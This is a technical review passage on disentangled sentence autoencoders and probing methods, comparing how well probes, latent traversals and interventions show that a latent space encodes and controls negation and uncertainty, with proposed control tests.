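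| Model | Same length, Yahoo | Same length, Yelp | Same first word, Yahoo | Same first word, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline LSTM encoder | 17.1% | 33.7% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| Frozen pretrained language model as encoder | 16.7% | 24.1% | 51.9% | 47.7% |
| Encoder first trained with an order-free decoder | 11.0% | 17.2% | 37.7% | 32.0% |

The order-free decoder gives the same word probabilities at every position, so information about the first word in particular helps it little. Bosc and Vincent trained the encoder with this decoder, then froze the encoder and trained a normal decoder on its output. This reduced memorisation but slightly worsened the model's overall fit to the text.

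They did not test whether the change makes it easier to add words. Their models also had at most 16 latent dimensions and a limited KL term. The 2022 model has 62 content dimensions and very low KL weights, so its encoder can store length and much else, and the remedies might be less effective there.

### Changing one factor and holding the others

Zhang and colleagues define localised control with two conditions. Let fₖ be the factor to change, a′ its new value, x the original sentence and x′ the output after the edit. Then

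P[fₖ(x′) = a′] ≥ 1 − ε_set, and

distance[fⱼ(x′), fⱼ(x)] ≤ ε_hold for every other factor j.

Here ε_set is the permitted failure rate and ε_hold is the permitted change in the other factors. In the flipping test, the full 2022 model's failure rate is 0.13 for removing negation and 0.62 for adding it. The test doesn't measure how much the other factors change, so the output with "would have" counts as a success because it became uncertain, although it also lost its negation.

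The researchers could have checked this with latent values they already had. After flipping uncertainty, they could have read the re-encoded output's negation value as well as its uncertainty value. The best comparison would be with the model's unedited reconstruction. Ordinary reconstruction already loses some cues, so any further loss would come from the edit. Content would need a separate check, such as asking people whether the edited and unedited outputs are about the same thing.

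The grading is another weakness, because the encoder that produced the latent values also scores the results in both the re-encoding and flipping tests. Its predictions agree well with the labels on real reviews, but many decoded sentences are ungrammatical, and nobody has measured its accuracy on those. It may also have learned to detect the labelling classifiers' cue words, in which case it would count a meaningless output as correct if it contained the right words. One published example of a successful uncertainty inversion on Yelp changes "should be" to "must be", though both "should" and "must" are on the list of uncertainty words.

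Bosc and Vincent trained a separate classifier on the original documents, applied it to the reconstructions, and compared its predictions with the original labels. This avoids relying on the model's own encoder, but Zhang and colleagues warn that pretrained classifiers can also be biased. Having people judge a small sample would show how far to trust either the encoder or the classifier.

### Traversal and vector arithmetic

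When a model has no labels to assign a factor to a space, researchers often use latent traversal. They move one latent variable through a range of values, keep the others fixed, and decode at each step. In *Disentangling Generative Factors in Natural Language with Discrete Variational Autoencoders*, Mercatali and Freitas did this for nine models on the template dataset dSentences. They counted a factor as disentangled only if the traversal changed it and left all the others unchanged. Their test therefore includes the second condition for localised control, which the flipping test omits.

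Mercatali and Freitas's discrete model, DCTC, passed for eight of the nine factors, FactorVAE for seven and β-TCVAE for six. Seven of the nine models passed for negation, while none passed for verb style (gerund or infinitive). But Mercatali and Freitas don't report how often a traversal may change another factor before they count it as a failure, so a model that is nearly always right may get the same mark as one that is always wrong.

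They also tested vector arithmetic. To remove negation, they encoded a list of affirmative sentences and a list of negated ones, took the difference between the two sets of encodings, and added it to the encodings of other negated sentences:

z′ = z + (s_affirmative − s_negated).

If negation corresponds to a consistent direction in the latent space, moving a negated sentence's latent values along that direction should make the decoded sentence affirmative. On Yelp, the check used the same parser that had supplied the negation labels. DCTC's accuracy for negation was 0.94 on dSentences and 0.96 on Yelp. For tense, which has three values, it was only 0.73 and 0.65.

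The closest figure in the 2022 study to compare with these negation scores is 87%, not 38%, because the procedure that Mercatali and Freitas describe removes negation, as do their examples. Even that comparison is rough, because the datasets and graders differ. A parser is a more independent judge than the model's own encoder, but here it checked only the target factor. For example, one model changed "he told me he could not exchange them" to "he told me he could be more attentive". The new sentence would pass because it is affirmative, even though it no longer mentions the exchange.

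DCTC gave "he told me he could exchange them", which is the input with one word removed. The 2022 model tends to fill such gaps, so this output suggests that DCTC stores length less rigidly. It is also surprising that DCTC could reproduce the rest of the sentence. On Yelp it had five variables, one with three values and four with two. If each variable took only one of its values, only 48 codes would be possible, far too few to identify a particular sentence. The variables must have carried more information than their categories, unless the model had other inputs that the paper does not describe. The Gumbel-Softmax approximation could allow this, since its values are continuous until the temperature reaches zero. Content might then be stored in the same variables as negation and tense.

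Zhang and colleagues describe latent search, a more flexible alternative that adjusts the latent vector step by step towards a stated goal, such as a classifier predicting the desired label. A search could change the stored length along with the negation value, so it might add cues more successfully. However, it takes more computation, and its success would be weaker evidence of separation because the search can alter every space at once.

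### Interpolating one dimension at a time

In ordinary interpolation, researchers decode points along the line between two encoded sentences. In *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text*, Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi instead change one dimension at a time. They start from one sentence's latent vector and move its first dimension to the value in the other sentence's vector, then the second, and so on. In a perfectly separated model with one dimension per factor, each step changes one factor.

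They used their toy sentences, such as "A9 B17 C13 D3". For the ideal representation, the four stages changed the numbers after A, B, C and D in turn. They then tested the two trained models that scored highest on Z-diff and on the mutual information gap:

| Representation | Changed by dimension 1 | Changed by dimensions 2–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | A | B, C and D, one per dimension |
| β-VAE with the highest Z-diff | A | Nothing |
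| MAT-VAE with the highest mutual information gap | A and B | Nothing |

The β-VAE produced B14, C14 and D12 at every step, including both endpoints. Two random sentences share their last three numbers only once in 8,000 pairs, so the decoder was almost certainly not recovering these numbers from the latent vector. The MAT-VAE is worse in another way, because its first dimension changes two independent factors, which disentanglement is supposed to prevent.

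These interpolations show that a model can get the best available score even when its decoder ignores most of the factors. There is only one interpolation per model, so we can't tell how often this happens. Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi suspect that the decoder's access to previous words is partly responsible, and suggest studying this next.

### VAEs built on pretrained language models

The 2022 model was trained from scratch on about 110,000 short English sentences, mostly reviews. A pretrained decoder might be better at placing "not" grammatically. Optimus (2020) connects the pretrained language models BERT and GPT-2 through a latent space, and the whole system is trained together. Later designs include AdaVAE (2022), which adapts GPT-2, and LlaMaVAE (2023), which combines a sentence-T5 encoder with the seven-billion-parameter decoder LLaMA.

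Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LangVAE and LangSpace*, present software for building such models without retraining the language models. Their method relies on the key–value cache, where a Transformer stores information about earlier tokens so that it can refer back to them. A linear layer turns the latent vector into extra cache entries,

h = Wz,

which the decoder then uses as additional context. With decoders of three to seven billion parameters, this reduced the number of parameters to train by more than 95%.

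They trained 24 configurations on about 12,500 short science explanations, with 128 latent dimensions. Reconstruction BLEU ranged from 0.11 to 0.84. The highest score came from the smallest model pair, BERT and GPT-2, when the encoder also received labels for semantic roles (who does what to whom). That configuration also had the lowest Z-diff, 0.43, compared with a high of 0.62, so better reconstruction did not go with better separation here. The BLEU scores may be inflated, since roughly 75 of the 200 evaluation sentences seem to have come from the training set.

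Carvalho and colleagues did not test whether the models can add or remove negation, but their interpolations suggest that output length can vary. Between "a primary schooler" and "a college student", one model produced "a high school", "a college" and finally "a student". However, it did not reproduce either endpoint exactly, so the change in length could reflect poor reconstruction.

*Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), a doctoral thesis by the 2025 survey's first author, adds an invertible network to a frozen pretrained autoencoder. The network rearranges the latent space so that sentences with the same content in a semantic role form a cluster. In Zhang's interpolation examples, training the network with cluster labels gave better localised control, which supports the 2022 study's finding that labels help to organise a latent space. But the factors are semantic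 roles, and replacing an animal with a plant usually needs no extra word, so these edits avoid the 2022 model's difficulty with "not".

It is therefore still unclear whether pretrained models solve the length problem. Their decoders should write more grammatical sentences, but a 128-dimensional latent space can easily store length. LangVAE's cache entries are also tied to positions in the sentence, which might make length easier to pass on. Repeating the 2022 flips on the same reviews with a pretrained decoder would help settle this, especially with a separate grader and a record of whether successful additions made the sentences longer.

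## What supervised probing can and cannot show

A probe predicts the negation label from the 2022 study's supervised negation space with an F1 of 0.961. A reader could take that score as support for any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | What it means for the negation space | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A classifier can predict the negation label from the latent value | A probe's score on new sentences, compared with chance |
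| Encoding | The value follows negation itself, not complaints or the word "not" | Sentences in which negation and its correlates come apart |
| Use | The decoder relies on the value when it writes a sentence | Changes to the latent value, followed by decoding |
| Control | A person can say what the value means and get a desired result by changing it | People's predictions and judgements of edited sentences |

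A probe score directly supports only the claim about prediction, because it measures how often a classifier was right on a particular set of sentences. If every complaint in that set is negated and nothing else is, a space that encodes complaints gets the same score as one that encodes negation. The test doesn't involve the decoder, so the score can't show whether the decoder uses the information. Even if the decoder does use the space to produce negation, the space may not encode negation, since the decoder could learn to insert "not" whenever the latent value indicates a complaint.

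Many probing studies between 2016 and 2019 trained classifiers to predict properties from neural networks, and they succeeded for a long list of properties. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

### Control tasks and selectivity

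Even the claim about prediction is ambiguous, because a flexible probe may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with random labels. Their main task was to predict a word's part of speech, out of 45 categories, from the vectors of ELMo, a pretrained language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always be labelled a preposition. No linguistic knowledge helps with these labels, so a probe can only memorise which word has which label. They define

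selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it is much better at memorising random labels, so its small advantage could come from the probe and not from ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units helped restrain the probe, but dropout, the usual method, did not reliably help.

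Selectivity can also change a comparison between representations. A linear probe for part of speech is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses word identity to guess the part of speech.

They assumed that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this assumption in *Probing via Prompting* on pretrained GPT-2 and a copy with random parameters. Besides ordinary probes, they tried a prompting method that learns a prefix of 200 artificial tokens to make GPT-2 itself output the label.

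| Method | Pretrained, real task | Pretrained, control | Random GPT-2, real task | Random GPT-2, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Neural network probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

Prompting learned the random labels with 74.5% accuracy on the pretrained model but only 7.7% on the random model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, presumably because a pretrained model makes words easy to tell apart. Which method is best also depends on the baseline. Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the pretrained model, but it learns the least from a random model.

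This objection means that selectivity does not measure how much of the score comes from the representation. A control task can still test a specific alternative explanation if its labels preserve what that explanation relies on and remove everything else. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) show how to do this in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They took hidden states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning and inserted each one into a run where the model had to answer immediately. A linear probe predicted which insertions would lead to the correct answer, with an average AUROC of 0.84 over 25 tasks for LLaMA 3.1 8B.

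States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so the probe might have detected only a state's position. To test this, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept the success rate at every position but randomised which questions succeeded. Probes trained on the shuffled labels had an average AUROC of only 0.55, so position explains little of the original score.

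### Why a probe may use a correlate

Researchers have long known that a probe will use a correlated feature if that makes it more accurate. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use a correlated feature even if the representation is perfectly disentangled and the real feature alone gives 100% accuracy.

For example, suppose a latent space has two dimensions. The first encodes negation and is positive for negated sentences and negative for the rest. The second is +1 for complaints and −1 for praise. Most sentences have a negation value of 3 or −3, and these clear cases include both complaints and praise. A few borderline sentences have a value of 1 or −1. The negated ones are all complaints, and the others are all praise.

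A probe that uses only the negation dimension classifies every sentence correctly, and the closest sentences are 1 unit from its boundary. A probe that weights both dimensions equally also classifies every sentence correctly, but leaves more room:

- Borderline negated complaint: (1 + 1) / √2 = 1.41.
- Clearly negated praise: (3 − 1) / √2 = 1.41.

Max-margin training produces the boundary with the most room on either side, which here is the second probe. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary if trained long enough on linearly separable data. The training score is perfect in both cases, but the second probe will misclassify a new sentence that is borderline negated (1) and strongly positive in tone (−2).

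The proof by Kumar and colleagues assumes a fixed representation and a correlate that separates the borderline cases. It shows that the correlate's weight is not zero, but not that it is large. How much this matters in practice has to be tested by experiment.

Their experiments suggest that it matters a great deal for methods that use probes to remove a factor. In the example above, iterative nullspace projection would remove the direction that weights both dimensions equally, which would move a clearly negated complaint from (3, 1) to (1, −1). Its negation value would still be positive, but its complaint value would now indicate praise.

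Kumar and colleagues tested this on real text, including MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts the other. They tried to remove information about the presence of words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", which often accompany contradictions. They first trained a contradiction classifier that did not use these words, so the removal should not have affected it. Wherever contradiction was correlated with the presence of these words, repeated projection eventually reduced the classifier to chance accuracy.

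On MultiNLI, adversarial training reduced the classifier's reliance on negation words but left a substantial amount. The adversary's accuracy fell only to about the level that the correlation between the labels would produce. Even a perfectly cleaned representation would give that accuracy, so we can't use it to tell whether the removal worked.

Kumar and colleagues instead look at cases where the correlation breaks down. For a negation probe, these would be negated praise and complaints without negation. Their spuriousness score is

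ψ = |1 − A / A*|,

where A is the probe's accuracy on those cases and A* is the accuracy of a clean probe, trained only on complaints or only on praise. If the ordinary probe gets 60% and the clean one 90%, the score is 0.33.

The negation space in the 2022 model has only one dimension, so a probe on it can't mix in a second. Any mixing would have to happen earlier, when the encoder is trained on a supervised objective that favors moving sentences away from the boundary. If the tone of a complaint helps separate borderline sentences, the encoder can add it to the negation value itself.

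### Truth probes that reverse when a statement is negated

Research on large language models provides an example of a probe that learned a correlate of its target. Researchers have trained many linear probes to predict from a model's hidden state whether a statement is true. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained such probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements like "The city of Paris is in France". They then tested the probes on negated statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

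The probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, which means they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. A probe that detected only whether the city and country belong together would behave the same way, because a match makes an affirmative statement true but a negated one false.

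Probes trained on the middle layers classified both affirmative and negated statements well. Poulis and colleagues compared a general direction, which indicates truth regardless of negation, with a reversing direction, whose meaning flips under negation. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. They explained equal shares at layer 12, and the general direction dominated by the middle layers. Accuracy on affirmative statements did not reflect this change.

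Poulis and colleagues found that probes of the same type failed at some layers of one model and succeeded at others. This complicates the proposal in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that success under negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. The training data matter too. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports that training probes on statements together with their opposites makes them generalise better. This fits the explanation above, because including opposites breaks the link between truth and a matching city and country.

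### What probes are good for

A sentence's latent vector cannot contain more information than the sentence, and the words of a sentence already determine whether it is negated. Showing that the vector retains this information is therefore a modest result. It is more useful to know that a simple classifier can extract it. A linear probe tests this kind of accessibility, which mutual information does not measure.

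Accessibility is sometimes enough. If a company wants to flag hedged sentences in reviews and has a probe that works on new reviews of the same kind, it doesn't matter whether a decoder would use the same information. It also matters little whether the probe relies on a correlate, as long as the correlation holds in the reviews the company applies the probe to.

Probes also need little compute. Once an encoder has processed the test sentences, fitting a logistic regression to 62 numbers per sentence takes seconds. Interventions require running the model again for each change. Mehrafarin and Konstas restricted theirs to three layers to limit compute, and their experiments still took about 8,000 GPU hours. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) uses the smallest GPT-2 partly because researchers can intervene on every layer of a model that size.

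Probes are therefore useful for deciding where to intervene. Poulis and colleagues probed every layer and found where the relation between truth and negation changes. Failed probes can also save work, because if several kinds of probe can't predict negation from a space, there is little reason to expect that space to control it.

### A worked test of the negation space

The following tests would show how far the 2022 negation space supports claims beyond prediction. They need control labels, sentences that separate cues from meaning, and people.

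Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, regard control tasks as inapplicable to whole sentences, because Hewitt and Liang defined them for individual words. They used probes on an untrained network as their baseline for sentence-level labels. But the weak negation labels in the 2022 study come from a weighted list of 20 words, and it is easy to build a random version of such a list:

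1. For each word on the negation list, draw a random word that is about equally common in reviews, and give it the same weight.
2. Add up the weights of the listed words in each sentence.
3. Label the highest-scoring 20.4% of sentences positive, to match the share of negated sentences in the SFU+Amazon test set.
4. Repeat with many random lists, leaving out any whose labels are clearly correlated with negation.

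Training a new model with the supervised objective on one of these random labels would show how much the F1 of 0.961 depends on negation. If the new model also scored about 0.96, the objective could train a model to encode almost any word list, and the original score would not be evidence of anything special about negation. This outcome is likely, since the encoder only has to add up 20 weights.

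The same random labels can put the leakage from the content space in context. In the full model, a probe on that space has a macro recall of 0.617 for negation. The control scores could turn out in three ways:

- **About 0.62 for the random lists:** the content space holds no more about negation cues than about other common words.
- **Well above 0.62:** the additional training objectives removed negation in particular.
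- **Close to 0.5:** negation leaks more than comparable words do.

Sentence length needs a separate control, because the content space encodes length and negation usually adds a word. Following Mehrafarin and Konstas, one could shuffle the real negation labels among sentences of the same length. If a probe trained on the shuffled labels also reached 0.617, length alone would explain the leakage.

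Control labels can't show whether the negation space follows words or meaning. That takes sentences in which the two disagree:

- **Negated without the usual cues:** "The camera lacks a strap" and "The charger fails to work" contain no word from the negation list. Each has an affirmative partner of the same length, "The camera has a strap" and "The charger starts to work".
- **Cues without negation:** "The camera is not only light but cheap" contains "not" and "but", both on the list, yet it asserts that the camera is light.

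With 200 sentences of each kind, the standard error of each result would be at most 3.5 percentage points. The table shows how to interpret the probe's predictions.

| "Lacks" and "fails to" | "Not only" | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Not negated | Negated | The space detects the listed cues |
| Negated | Not negated | The space follows meaning beyond the listed cues |
| Negated | Negated | The space detects a wider set of cues, or a negative tone |
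| Not negated | Not negated | The space recognises some exceptions for "not" but misses negation in verbs |

The first row is the most likely result because word lists produced most of the training labels. Whoever runs the test should decide beforehand whether "lacks" counts as negation. If the definition covers only grammatical negation, "not negated" is the correct answer for these sentences.

Tone can be mistaken for negation because "lacks" and "fails to" usually express complaints. "The camera lacks flaws" and "The film fails to disappoint" use the same negation but express praise, while "The strap is ugly" is a complaint without negation. If the space classified "The strap is ugly" as negated and "The camera lacks flaws" as not negated, it would be separating sentences by tone rather than negation.

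Testing whether the model uses the information a probe finds requires running the decoder. The flipping results show that the decoder's output depends on the negation value, but not which aspect of negation the value controls. One could flip the value for "The camera lacks a strap", which is negative without containing "not", and see whether the output becomes "The camera has a strap".

For control, people would see a few example edits and then predict how the same change would affect new sentences. A second group would do the same for a random direction in the latent space. If both groups predicted equally well, the label "negation" would not help people understand the space.

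### Changing one attribute and preserving the rest

Researchers working on large language models have built benchmarks around interventions. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, test whether a method can find the part of a hidden state that holds one attribute of an entity, such as the continent of a city. The test works as follows:

1. The model processes "Paris is in the continent of".
2. The researchers replace the supposed continent feature with its value from a sentence about Tokyo.
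3. The model should now answer "Asia".
4. They make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The model should still answer "French".

Cause is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as intended. Iso is the share in which the other attributes stay the same, averaged over those attributes. The final score is the average of the two:

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso).

The table gives the scores for Llama2-7B, averaged over cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

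| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole hidden state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal component analysis | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Replacing the whole state changes everything about the city, so a score of about 40 is the baseline. The linear probe scores 8 to 11 points higher. DAS does better because it searches for a subspace where the replacement produces the intended answer, rather than learning to predict the attribute. Its multi-task version also penalises changes to other attributes. These methods train on what the benchmark measures, but the test uses entities or prompts absent from the training data.

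Some attributes were hard to separate with any supervised method. Changing a city's country also tended to change its language, and latitude and longitude were similarly entangled, but language and continent could be separated. Huang and colleagues point out that a perfect score may be impossible if the model doesn't represent two attributes separately. A low score can therefore reflect a limitation of either the method or the model.

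That ambiguity also affects the result for sparse autoencoders. Huang and colleagues chose the relevant latents with a linear classifier, so the score partly measures how well a probe selects features for an intervention. The autoencoder also reconstructs the hidden state imperfectly, which can change the model's answers. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) instead trains a mask to select which latents to transfer from one city to another. This removes the probe from the selection step, but the result then depends on how well the mask trains.

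Averaging Cause and Iso gives some credit to a method that changes everything. *MIB* (2025), which includes part of RAVEL, balances its prompts so that half the interventions should change the answer and half should not. With this balance, replacing the full vector fails completely. The flipping test in the 2022 study lacks this balance because it checks only the factor that should change.

### Directions that predict and directions that steer

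A linear probe's weights define a direction in the latent space, and it is tempting to move a representation along that direction to change the factor. But the best direction for prediction can be a poor one for steering. Suppose

h₁ = y + e and h₂ = e,

where y is the factor and e is noise that both dimensions share. The best probe computes h₁ − h₂, which cancels the noise and recovers y exactly. Its direction is (1, −1). When y changes, however, only h₁ moves, so the direction for changing the factor is (1, 0). Moving along the probe's direction would also change h₂, which has nothing to do with y.

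Mehrafarin and Konstas measured this difference in their own probes. The median cosine similarity between a probe's weights and the activity pattern associated with its prediction was 0.30 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B, where 1 means the same direction. The activity pattern had almost the same direction as the difference between the class means, with a median similarity of 0.99, so they built their steering directions from means.

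Even those directions worked only when they were specific to a question. Directions built from the successful and failed states of a question's own reasoning raised LLaMA's average accuracy on immediate answers from 46% to 85%. Averaging the directions over all the questions in a task left accuracy at 46%, even though a single probe per task could predict which states would succeed.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares how well a family of directions, ranging from one that adjusts for correlated variation to the plain difference between means, predicts and steers when the side effects of steering are held constant. Prediction and steering favored different directions more clearly for truthfulness and sentiment than for whether a model knows an answer. The size of the gap therefore depends on the concept, and whether it is small for negation has to be tested.

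### Negation and uncertainty inside large language models

A model can register a factor such as negation without acting on it correctly. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Adding the negation shifted the models' preferences in the right direction in 95% to 98% of cases. Yet the models preferred the correct answer to the wrong one in only 45% to 58% of negated prompts, compared with at least 92% of prompts without negation.

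Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to attention in the later layers, which promoted words associated with the negated concept. When they stopped the later layers from moving information between words, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. For each model, they chose the starting layer that worked best on these same prompts, so the figures may be slightly high. Still, the improvement shows that the models had usable information about negation that later processing overrode.

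In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found similar failures in eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. They negated questions that a model had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, more often when they had been confident in it.

In Gemma 3-12B-IT, adding negation moved the hidden states in a similar direction across very different questions. Yoon and colleagues subtracted this average change from cases where the model had successfully given a different answer, and the original answer returned in up to 48.6% of these cases. This is direct evidence that the model uses the direction, and a probe could not have provided it. More than half of the answers did not revert, so the direction is not the whole mechanism.

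They also identified attention heads and neurons that help carry out the change. Resetting these components to the values they take without negation affected the model's preferences more than resetting matched random components did, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the effect.

The two studies describe the mechanism differently. Zhou and colleagues found that models mainly build a representation of the negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid" and "liquid". Yoon and colleagues found that models suppress the original answer and promote a default alternative, such as "Paris". The prompts may account for the difference, because an animal that is not an amphibian belongs to another category, while a city that is not the capital of Spain is still a city. If so, "negation" might not be a single factor even within one model.

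Uncertainty has received less causal testing. *Mapping Clinical Doubt* (2025) measures how strongly small language models respond to words such as "might" and "could". In LLaMA 3.2-1B-Instruct, the paper's sensitivity measure rises from 2.67 at the first layer to 31.96 at layer 15. A matched control would help here too, by testing whether swapping any two ordinary words also has a larger effect in later layers. If it does, the increase is not specific to uncertainty.

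Probing a language model also requires distinguishing the uncertainty a text expresses from the model's own uncertainty, a distinction the 2022 study could leave aside. A model may be confident even when it writes "probably". According to research reviewed in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), hedging words don't reliably reflect a model's internal confidence. A probe trained on them may therefore be no use for detecting when a model is likely to be wrong.

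*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) distinguishes verbal uncertainty, which is how uncertain an answer sounds, from semantic uncertainty, which is how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. It trains separate linear probes to predict each. Answers that sound certain despite high semantic uncertainty count as hallucinations, and using both predictions detects them better than using semantic uncertainty alone. The study also goes beyond prediction to test whether the model uses the verbal-uncertainty direction, by adding it to the hidden states at different strengths and measuring how uncertain the answers then sound.
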